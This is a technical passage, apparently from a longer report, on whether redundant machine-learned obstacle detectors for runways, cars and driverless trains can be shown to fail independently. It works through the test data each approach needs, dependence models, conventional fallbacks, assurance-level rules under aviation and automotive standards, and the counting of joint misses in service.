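The formula is for a two-sided interval, but the values of z² quoted with it, 2.7 at 95% confidence and 13.8 at 99.99%, are one-sided. The two-sided values are 3.8 and 15.1. This matters little because only positive correlation is dangerous. The target for ρ is also too lenient, which is a larger problem. If ρ equals p_sub, the joint failure rate is p_sub² + ρ · p_sub, which is twice the tolerable rate.

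The method's most serious weakness is its normal approximation. The runway models miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and can tolerate a ρ of 0.009, so the method requires 2.7/0.009², or about 33,000 encounters. That is a ninth of what the exact calculation requires. In 33,000 encounters each model misses about 33 obstacles, so a single joint miss raises the measured ρ by 0.03. The measured ρ can be −0.001 or about 0.03 but nothing in between, whereas the formula assumes a smooth bell curve. A team that stopped after 33,000 encounters without a joint miss would have an upper limit of 9 in 100,000 on the joint miss rate.

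### The same problem in automated driving

Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled camera images, or frames, it would take to show that an automated car's perception is safer than a human driver. They started from German traffic in 2019, when people drove at least 250 million kilometres for each death. Their most favourable assumptions were that the car should be 10 times safer than people, that perception errors may account for half of the acceptable risk, and that one frame every 10 metres and 95% confidence are enough. The least favourable were a car 100 times safer, a tenth of the acceptable risk, one frame every metre, 99.99% confidence and ten times as many kilometres per death.

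| What the test relies on | Frames, most favourable | Frames, least favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test of the whole system | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |
| Two independent subsystems | 52 million | 99 billion |
| Two subsystems with ρ = 0.01 | 37 billion | 490 trillion |

In the favourable case, a correlation of 0.01 increases the data needed about 700-fold, from 52 million frames to 37 billion. At about €0.78 a frame, the lowest labelling cost considered, the total rises from €40 million, which is affordable, to €29 billion, which may not be. Labelling 1.5 trillion frames would cost over €1 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. The 37 billion frames also exclude the data needed to show that the correlation really is 0.01, and the paper's own networks had far higher correlations.

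The figure of 52 million depends on what counts as one trial. The calculation treats each kilometre as a trial and then assumes 100 frames per kilometre. If each frame is a trial, the same formula gives only about 5 million. The estimate for the direct test stays the same either way, because the tolerable failure rate per trial falls in proportion as the number of trials grows. The estimate for two subsystems changes because its formula contains a square root.

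The choice of trial also changes what independence means. If the trial is a kilometre, two subsystems that fail 900 metres apart within it have failed together, but if it is a frame, they have to fail within the same 10 metres. For the runway models, the natural trial is a complete encounter, because one model can make up for the other's miss during that time.

### Can a team manage with less data?

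*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten the test drives that car makers use to show that a system is safe enough under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard. Every method had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace real driving. The review covers failures in general, but most of the methods also apply to joint misses.

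One method in the standard is redundancy. If an analysis finds no shared failure modes, the developer may test each channel against a more lenient target. Betschinske and colleagues mention a more careful version by Berk and others that uses a *beta-binomial model*, in which the probability of an error varies from one situation to the next and affects all the sensors together. This model is a mathematically convenient form of Eckhardt and Lee's varying difficulty. But using it requires a value for the amount of variation, and when failures are rare, estimating that value requires observing joint failures.

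The simplest statistical way to reduce the data needed is to require less confidence. An example in ISO 21448 uses 67%, which would cut the runway test from 300,000 encounters to 111,000. A pair of models exactly at the limit would then pass one test in three.

Bayesian methods combine the test results with a *prior*, which describes what the team believed beforehand. With a flat prior, where all miss rates are equally plausible, the runway pair still needs 300,000 encounters. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero. It reduces the number to 192,000, but only because the team starts from a more optimistic belief, without any more evidence about the models. The team could also base a prior on earlier versions of the models, but Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly alter its behaviour.

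Sequential tests let the team check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is sufficient. After a joint miss, the team can continue the test instead of starting again. Sequential tests rarely reduce the testing needed when no failures occur. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard sequential test at 99% confidence can need less driving than the zero-failure test only if the developer accepts that a system good enough to pass would fail the test more than 92% of the time.

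**More difficult encounters.** A team can reduce the data needed far more by testing where joint misses are likely. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult and all joint misses happen there. If the team stages 3,000 difficult encounters and sees no joint miss, the joint miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 among difficult encounters and below 1 in 100,000 overall. This takes a hundredth of the data that ordinary encounters would require. It also quickly exposes models that fail together, since the two with the grey-crate weakness would share about 30 misses in those 3,000 encounters.

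The calculation requires the team to know what share of encounters are difficult and to be right that joint misses occur only in those encounters. If the pair also misses 1 in 100,000 obstacles because of a condition nobody listed, the staged test won't reveal it. Checking ordinary encounters to the same standard would take about 300,000 of them. The team has replaced an assumption about the models with an assumption about its list of difficult conditions. That may be easier to defend, because experts can inspect the list and the team can check the 1% share of difficult encounters against service records.

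Stratified sampling applies the same idea to several conditions, each with its own test and known share of landings. In *importance sampling*, a further generalisation, the team draws difficult encounters more often than they occur in service and weights each result to correct for this. If dusk accounts for 10% of landings but half of the test, each dusk encounter gets a weight of 0.2 and each daytime encounter a weight of 1.8. Because daytime is under-sampled, a joint miss by day counts nine times as much as one at dusk, and a single unexpected one can change the estimate substantially.

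Researchers commonly use importance sampling in simulations of automated driving. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to real test drives and describe that use as hypothetical. A route has too many properties to weight them all reliably, and a property that coincides with failures may not cause them.

*Extreme value analysis* uses near misses to estimate how often failures will occur. For the runway pair, the team could record the margin, in seconds, between the first alert from either model and the last safe moment. It would then extrapolate from the smallest margins to a margin of zero, where both models have failed. Betschinske and colleagues cite work by Åsljung and others that predicted collision rates from much less driving than an ordinary test would need. The predictions were consistent with traffic statistics but depended heavily on the measure chosen.

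For joint misses, the method assumes that a complete miss is an extreme case of a late alert. This may be true for a deer that both models detect only when it is close, but it is probably false for a crate that neither model can distinguish from the concrete at any distance, because there would be no sign of such a miss in the other encounters.

**Simulation.** A simulator can produce 300,000 encounters cheaply, but Betschinske and colleagues report that models of sensors and surroundings are not yet accurate enough to replace real driving completely. To test redundancy, the simulator must also reproduce how conditions affect both sensors together. If it adds random noise to the camera and thermal images separately, their errors will be more independent than they are in reality, and the test will partly reflect the programmer's assumption of independence.

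**Searching for joint failures.** A team can search for encounters in which both models fail, instead of sampling encounters. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) simulated a train that runs on the real output of a signal-detecting AI system and a separate program that checks its answers. They used the simulation to find weaknesses in both. A simulation like this could also log every case where the AI system is wrong and the checker accepts its answer.

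A search can refute a claim of independence and point to the cause of the shared failure, but it doesn't show how often that failure will happen. If a program examines 50,000 simulated scenes chosen for their difficulty and finds 20 joint misses, that ratio doesn't estimate the rate of joint misses in real landings. The results are more useful for deciding which conditions to stage in tests. A team could search for shared weaknesses, run many tests under the conditions it finds, and use ordinary landings to look for anything the search overlooked.

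### Tests proposed for driverless trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) tried to demonstrate independence in an obstacle detector they designed for unstaffed freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h. The detector must not fail to report an obstacle more than once in 10 million hours. They acknowledge that EN 50129, a European railway safety standard, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults, not against errors that a network has learned.

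The design has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other uses a neural network, and either can report an obstacle. The train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, wiring and power supplies.

That leaves bad weather and the possibility that two channels evaluate images in a similar way. Gleirscher and colleagues set the weather aside because the sensors can detect it. Fog produces a series of identical images without recognisable shapes, while snow and sandstorms look like white noise, and in either case the train stops. This is reasonable for dense fog, but at dusk or in thin mist the image looks normal even though the obstacle isn't visible.

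To rule out similar evaluation, they propose a statistical test that compares the pixels the channels rely on instead of counting shared misses. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' essential pixels are independent. If they aren't, the developers retrain or redesign the network. If the channels pass, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently, and they multiply the miss rates.

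This conclusion doesn't follow, because one channel might rely on an object's outline and the other on its surface, and poor light can hide both. The test could also reject good pairs. When a deer stands on the track, both channels should rely on the pixels that show the deer, so the essential pixels of two working channels will overlap. The paper also doesn't explain how to reduce the number of possible pixel patterns enough to carry out the test. Even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, far too many for a chi-squared table.

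A great deal depends on this step. The example assumes that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, so a module misses 0.04², or 0.16%. With two obstacles or degraded images a day, the three modules together fail

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour

This is about 300 times better than required. (For a single module, the paper gives 6 failures in 100,000 hours, but multiplying its own figures gives 13.) The result depends on the assumption that all six channels miss obstacles independently. If a shared weakness made all six miss the same 1 obstacle in 100,000, the hazard rate would be eight times the limit.

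Independence would be easy to test directly for a single module, because the channels miss so many obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues already plan to run both channels on the same images in the same order, so they would only need to record the misses in a two-by-two table. In 10,000 independent images of obstacles, each channel would miss about 400, and if the channels were independent, about 16 of those misses would be shared. An expected count of 16 is enough for a chi-squared test, and 40 shared misses would clearly refute independence. If 16 misses were shared, the 95% upper limit on the module's miss rate would be 0.24%.

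*A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a later report by part of the group, presents a statistical test that gives an upper confidence limit for a trained network's remaining error. The test takes the network's internal structure into account to justify that the samples cover it thoroughly. It could provide a better estimate of the 4%, but a limit on one network's errors doesn't limit the errors it shares with another channel.

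The direct test would take too long for all three modules together. At two encounters a day, the hazard limit allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 encounters. Showing that the system meets this limit, without assuming independence between the modules, would take 2.5 million encounters without a joint miss, or about 3,400 years of operation for one train.

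## What can be claimed when independence cannot be shown?

An applicant with two runway models and 30,000 test encounters has too little data to show that their misses are independent or that the pair meets its requirement. The applicant can make a weaker claim or change the design so that the argument depends less on how often the models' errors coincide. Each option replaces the independence assumption with another assumption, and some of these are no easier to defend.

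### Claiming the measured rate

The most cautious claim that still gives credit for the second model is the joint miss rate measured for this pair. It assumes only that the test encounters resemble those in service. After 30,000 encounters without a joint miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times the permitted rate. After 3,000 such encounters, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which is no better than the applicant already claims for each model alone.

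A weaker result may be enough if the requirement was stricter than necessary. Betschinske and colleagues describe how ISO 21448 allows for faults that do no harm:

permitted fault rate = permitted harm rate / (P(exposure) · P(no control) · P(severity))

The three probabilities are that the circumstances allow harm, that nobody can then prevent it, and that the result is severe enough to count. Suppose the runway requirement assumed that every obstacle missed by both models leads to a collision. If pilots would see and avoid nine out of ten of these, the pair could miss 1 in 10,000 obstacles and still meet the requirement, and the 30,000 encounters would be enough.

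But the pilots have to see the obstacles that both models missed, many of which may be grey objects at dusk. If the pilots avoid only half of these obstacles, the limit is 1 in 50,000 and the test needs 150,000 encounters. The applicant now has to estimate the dependence between the models' failures and the pilots' failures.

The system could also be used only where obstacles are rarer. The rate of joint misses per landing is the joint miss rate per encounter multiplied by the number of encounters per landing. Airports with good fences and frequent runway inspections might have a tenth as many obstacles, which would offset a joint miss rate ten times too high. If each factor has an upper limit at 97.5% confidence, the product of those limits is an upper limit on the rate per landing at 95% confidence or more. However, inspectors are likely to find large, obvious objects first, so the remaining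 obstacles may be harder to detect and the miss rate per encounter could rise.

### Assuming a limit on dependence

The *beta-factor model* applies the β of redundant hardware to the models. A share β of each item's failures disables both items, and the remaining failures are independent. If each item fails with probability p,

p_AB = β · p + ((1 − β) · p)²

With β = 0.1, the runway pair misses about 1 obstacle in 10,000 together. To meet the requirement, β has to be about 0.009 or less.

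In the *beta-binomial model*, the difficulty of the input follows a beta distribution, whose two parameters, a and b, determine the failure rate and the correlation:

p = a / (a + b)  and  ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1)

The runway pair just meets its requirement when ρ is again 0.009, which corresponds to a = 0.11 and b = 110.

The beta-factor and beta-binomial models give nearly the same answer for two redundant items but very different answers for three. Suppose any one alert is enough and each pair of runway models just meets the requirement. Under the beta-factor model, a third runway model hardly helps, because a common cause disables all three, and they miss the same obstacle about once in 110,000 encounters. Under the beta-binomial model, the third runway model detects 98% of the obstacles that the other two miss, and all three miss the same one about once in 5 million encounters. Data on joint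 failures of two runway models can't show which description is right. A gap in the labelling rules that affects every runway model fits the beta-factor model, while a crate that each runway model misses one time in ten fits the beta-binomial model better. Without data on all three runway models, the beta-factor result is the more cautious choice.

Either way, someone has to justify the value of β. For hardware, IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has a checklist on which engineers score the design for features such as separation and diversity. The score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for logic units, or between 1% and 10% for sensors. The runway pair would narrowly fail its requirement at 1% and comfortably meet it at 0.5%, so a few points on the checklist could decide whether it passes. The checklist is for random hardware failures, and trained models have no comparable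 failure history from which to calibrate a similar one.

Published experiments don't support a low enough value either. Models that received the same image mostly had error correlations between 0.5 and 0.8, and the lowest correlation for a camera and a lidar was 0.16. An applicant might cautiously choose β = 0.5 and claim that the pair misses 5 obstacles in 10,000, half as many as a single model. The applicant would still need evidence that β = 0.5 is justified for the pair in question.

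β, the share of one model's misses that the other model also makes, can change when the models improve. Suppose both models always miss objects under a tarpaulin, which account for 5 of every 100,000 encounters. While each model misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, β is 0.05. Further training then reduces each model's misses to 2 in 10,000 but doesn't help with tarpaulins, so β rises to 0.25. An applicant who kept the old value would calculate a joint miss rate of 1 in 100,000 and conclude that the pair now just meets the requirement, when it would still miss 5 in 100,000.

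The best justification for β would be a count of shared misses, but that takes as many encounters as testing the pair directly.

### The dispute over sensor channels

Car makers have a strong incentive to accept some assumption about dependence, because testing a whole automated car directly takes far too long. An annex to ISO 21448 allows a more lenient test target for each redundant channel. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this target applies only if each channel can perform the function alone, one working channel is enough for safety, and the statistical model accounts for any failure modes the channels share.

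Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, has built its approach around this idea, developing one channel that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, and testing them separately. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Mobileye staff calculate that about 100,000 examples, instead of a billion, could be enough to check a limit of one dangerous error in a billion.

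The calculation needs only the near-independence that the paper assumes, with its modest factor c:

p_AB ≤ c · p_A · p_B

The next table compares this assumption with the beta-factor model for the runway pair. The last column gives the number of encounters that each model must complete without a miss, at 95% confidence for the two results together:

| Assumption | Each model may miss | Encounters per model |
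|---|---|---|
| c = 1 (independence) | 1 in 316 | 1,200 |
| c = 2 | 1 in 447 | 1,650 |
| c = 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,700 |
| β = 0.01 | 1 in 1,090 | 4,000 |
| β = 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 |
| β = 0.5 | 1 in 50,000 | 184,000 |
| None (direct test of the pair) | – | 300,000 |

Separate testing saves a great deal of data when c is modest, even if the errors are somewhat dependent, but the saving shrinks quickly if the models have a fixed share of their failures in common.

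The main objection comes from Gottschalk and colleagues, who found that their networks' errors were far from independent and that showing a sufficiently low correlation would use up the data that separate testing is meant to save. A supporter of separate channels can reply that most of those networks were given the same image rather than input from different sensors.

The nuScenes driving data support Mobileye less than they seem to. Joint misses by the camera and the lidar were only about 1.5 times as frequent as they would be under independence, but this ratio can't be large when misses are common. If the camera misses 54% of objects and the lidar 40%, the ratio can't exceed 1.9 even if the camera misses everything the lidar misses. Beyond 50 metres, the ratio was 1.2 and its maximum was 1.3. The nearest objects are more informative, because the ratio was 1.8 and could have reached 5.3.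 For two runway models that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, the ratio could be as high as 1,000.

So Mobileye's arithmetic is sound, but these data don't show that c stays small when failures are rare. An applicant who assumes c = 2 for a safety-critical detector relies mainly on an argument from physics, which doesn't cover shared causes such as a wrong calibration or a gap in the labels. Betschinske and colleagues rate the threat to validity as moderate. They recommend fully understanding the system's internal structure, because a simplified view makes it easier to overlook dependence.

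### Adding a conventional fallback

Instead of a second learned model, the safeguard can be a simple controller that engineers can verify. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha proposed for control systems, a complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and the simple controller takes over when the system approaches an unsafe state.

*Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier version for self-driving cars called Perception Simplex. A conventional algorithm groups lidar points into objects, and engineers can work out which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. At distance x, an obstacle's height y has to satisfy

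y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If this layer detects a critical obstacle that the learned layer missed, the car brakes to a stop. The detection range determines the maximum speed at which it can always stop in time.

Suppose a similar fallback for the runway has k = 0.002 and b = 0.1 metres. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle 2.1 metres high at 1,000 metres. For a crate one metre high, that guarantee holds only within 450 metres, which is about six seconds away at approach speed. The aircraft can't stop in the air, so detection would have to leave the crew enough time to go around.

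Perception Simplex assumes that the safety layer never fails within its verified domain. If that is true, it doesn't matter there whether the learned model's errors are correlated with anything. Outside the domain, the safety layer has no guarantee, and in the worst case it misses every obstacle that the learned model misses. In that case, the system meets the runway requirement only if at most 1% of the learned model's misses lie outside the domain.

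This may be hard to achieve. If 5% of obstacles are too small for the guarantee and the model misses small and large obstacles at the same rate, the system could miss 5 in 100,000, five times the number allowed. If half of the model's misses are small obstacles, which seems likely, the system could miss 5 in 10,000. Small, distant objects are difficult for both the learned model and the fallback, so the two still share a difficulty at the edge of the verified domain.

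EASA lists a conventional backup among its means of reducing risk. The system monitors the learned constituent's output, disables it if necessary, and switches to the backup. An applicant can add this backup to compensate for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, which includes the requirement to verify independence. The backup may itself need independence requirements. An applicant who can't verify that two models are independent therefore has to revise the architecture so that it no longer relies on their independence, rather than just add a backup and leave the assessment unchanged.

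In its 2026 conference paper, EASA takes a similar view of AI tools used by approved organisations. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The runway fallback does not fully verify the model's output, because it can check only what the model outputs about obstacles in the fallback's domain.

#### What happens when the fallback uses learned outputs?

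A simple fallback tends to intervene too often. Perception Simplex brakes for obstacles in the next lane because it has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the fallback use the learned layer's lane detection, so it brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane.

The proof represents the system as a diagram in which faults travel along arrows from one function to the next. A learned function counts as independent of obstacle detection if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. If the fallback uses only such functions, and they work correctly, a fault in obstacle detection alone still can't cause a system failure. If lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, there is no guarantee, and the risk lies between that of Perception Simplex and that of the unprotected system:

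f₁ ≤ f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ ≤ f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂

Here f₁ is the probability that a lane fault directly causes a system failure, f₂ is the same probability for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ is the probability that a lane fault misleads the fallback. With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.5 and f₃ = 0.4, the three risks are 20%, 36% and 60%.

The fallback must not use functions that feed into obstacle detection, such as shared pre-processing, because one fault there could make both fail. But two functions count as independent if they share only an input. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, and in the example they are outputs of a single end-to-end network. Low sun could make both wrong, and the theorem gives no estimate of how often that happens.

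For the runway, a fallback might use a learned runway outline to ignore objects on the grass. Suppose that whenever the obstacle model misses something, there is a 10% chance that the outline is wrong too, and half of the wrong outlines exclude the obstacle. Even a fallback with a perfect lidar detector would then let through

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 in 100,000

which is five times the limit. If the outline were wrong in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, independently of the obstacle model, the result would be 5 in 10 million.

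*Synergistic Simplex* defends the fallback's reliance on lane detection by comparing lane detection to brakes, which a car needs anyway. A car that misjudges its lane is in danger whether or not the fallback uses that information. The comparison is weaker for an aircraft that follows a radio landing beam, because a wrong runway outline might do no harm until the fallback relies on it. The guarantee also assumes working sensors and static obstacles, so it doesn't cover a deer running across the runway. The main simulations used injected faults in daylight and clear weather, so they can't show how often the two functions fail together naturally.

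### Asking for no credit

The applicant can also keep the second model without claiming that it reduces missed obstacles. If either model can raise the alert, the pair never misses more obstacles than the better model does alone. The applicant can therefore claim 1 miss in 1,000 without assuming anything about dependence.

This doesn't work for a two-out-of-three voter. The voter misses an obstacle only when at least two models miss it, and the three models together have 3 misses per 1,000 encounters. In the worst case, the voter misses 1.5 obstacles per 1,000 encounters, compared with 1 for a single model.

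Without credit for redundancy, a single model would have to miss no more than 1 in 100,000 encounters to meet the runway requirement. That is a hundredth of the current miss rate, and demonstrating it would again take about 300,000 encounters. Otherwise, the applicant can limit the system to uses where a miss has less severe consequences, such as aiding pilots who are already watching the runway. In either case, the second model adds cost and false alerts.

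#### Sharing an assurance level

Redundancy can also justify a lower development assurance level, without a calculated failure rate. A function whose failure would be hazardous normally needs level B. Under ED-79B/ARP4754B, if two independent items have to fail to cause the hazard, developers can build both to level C, or one to level B and the other to a level as low as D. A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs level A, but with two such items, developers can build both to level B, or one to level A and the other to level C or higher.

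The independence required here is functional independence and item development independence, neither of which protects both models from a grey crate at dusk.

EASA rules out levels A and B, and any level reduction, for items within AI/ML constituents because there is little operational experience with the new guidance and because some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels have no means of compliance. It intends to revisit these limits as experience grows.

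If a missed obstacle is hazardous, two level-C models could share the function under the ordinary rules. Under the EASA limits, each would apparently need level B, which EASA doesn't yet accept. The wording leaves some doubt, because EASA also allows different constituents in one system to have different levels, though that may refer only to constituents with different functions. An applicant who wants to rely on this allowance should settle the question with EASA early.

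#### Decomposition in ISO 26262

For cars, ISO 26262 has a similar mechanism called *decomposition*. Its integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers can split a level D requirement into two at level B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM (ordinary quality management). Each element must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself. The developers must also show that no plausible cause can make both elements fail, or that suitable measures control every such cause. Duplicating the same software is generally not enough.

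Decomposition lowers the rigour of development but leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged, so it doesn't justify multiplying two models' miss rates. A runway model that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 also probably doesn't satisfy the original requirement by itself.

Morikawa and Matsubara know of no other way to lower an integrity level after the hazard analysis. They therefore expect that redundant learned components may still need protection against systematic failures at the original level. If a monitor is sufficiently independent, it takes on the original level and the learned component no longer counts as safety-related. This approach is simpler to argue for, but it requires a monitor that can perform the safety function.

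The rules use the word "independent" for different things:

| Rule | What independence allows | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| ED-79B/ARP4754B | Lower development levels | Different functions or requirements, and separate development |
| ISO 26262 | Lower integrity levels | Each element is sufficient alone, and no uncontrolled cause can disable both |
| ISO 21448 annex | A more lenient test target for each channel | No shared failure modes, or a model that includes them |
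| EASA's MOC SA-01-9 | Reliance on the expected improvement | That the improvement occurs, for example through uncorrelated errors |

An applicant can satisfy the first two rows and still have two detectors that miss the same crate. The second row allows this because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, not the limits of a model that works as built.

### Counting joint failures in service

Service data can contradict whichever claim the applicant makes. For aircraft, EASA suggests meeting its monitoring objective through "candidate certification maintenance requirements", which can lead to mandatory periodic checks. The data should cover accidents, incidents and near misses, and make it possible to find root causes. The applicant can then repeat the initial safety analysis with the new figures. ISO 21448 likewise requires car makers to monitor whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate.

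Joint misses are hard to count because the system can't detect them. If one model misses an obstacle and the other raises an alert, the log records a disagreement, but if both miss it, the log looks the same as for a clear runway. Finding joint misses requires another source, such as crew reports, runway inspections or a later review of the recorded images.

Biologists estimate the number of animals they never saw by comparing two separate counts, and an applicant might be tempted to use the same method:

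estimated joint misses = (missed only by A × missed only by B) / detected by both

In the earlier test of 100,000 encounters, the formula gives 95 × 95 / 99,805, or about 0.09 shared misses, but the models shared five. The formula assumes that the two models miss obstacles independently, so it can't be used to check that assumption.

Obstacles are also rare. If a fleet makes 10 million landings a year and meets an obstacle on 1 in every 10,000, it has 1,000 encounters a year. The requirement allows one joint miss per century at that rate. The pair with the grey-crate weakness, which misses ten times as many as allowed, would have a joint miss about every ten years. A few years without one are therefore weak evidence that the pair is safe.

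A single confirmed joint miss is much stronger evidence and should be enough to reopen the claim. A pair that only just met the requirement would have a 1% chance of a joint miss in the first year. Even if the applicant had completed 300,000 test encounters without one, adding this miss and the year's 1,000 encounters would raise the upper limit on the joint-miss rate to 1.6 in 100,000, above the permitted rate.

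Near misses can point to a shared weakness before both models miss the same obstacle. The applicant could count encounters in which one model missed the obstacle and the other raised the alert less than two seconds before the last safe moment. Several such cases at dusk would suggest that the models share a weakness in that light. False alerts provide more data. At 5 per 1,000 approaches, each model would produce about 50,000 a year, and about 250 of these would coincide with the other model's if the models raised them independently. A much larger overlap would show that something affects both models, although the cause might be unrelated to missed obstacles.

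If the investigation finds an unsafe condition, the authority can issue a directive under the existing airworthiness rules that requires corrective action. The airline might have to stop using the system at dusk, or the applicant might have to withdraw the credit claimed for the second model. If the developers retrain either model, they have to test the pair again, because the earlier results apply only to the original pair.
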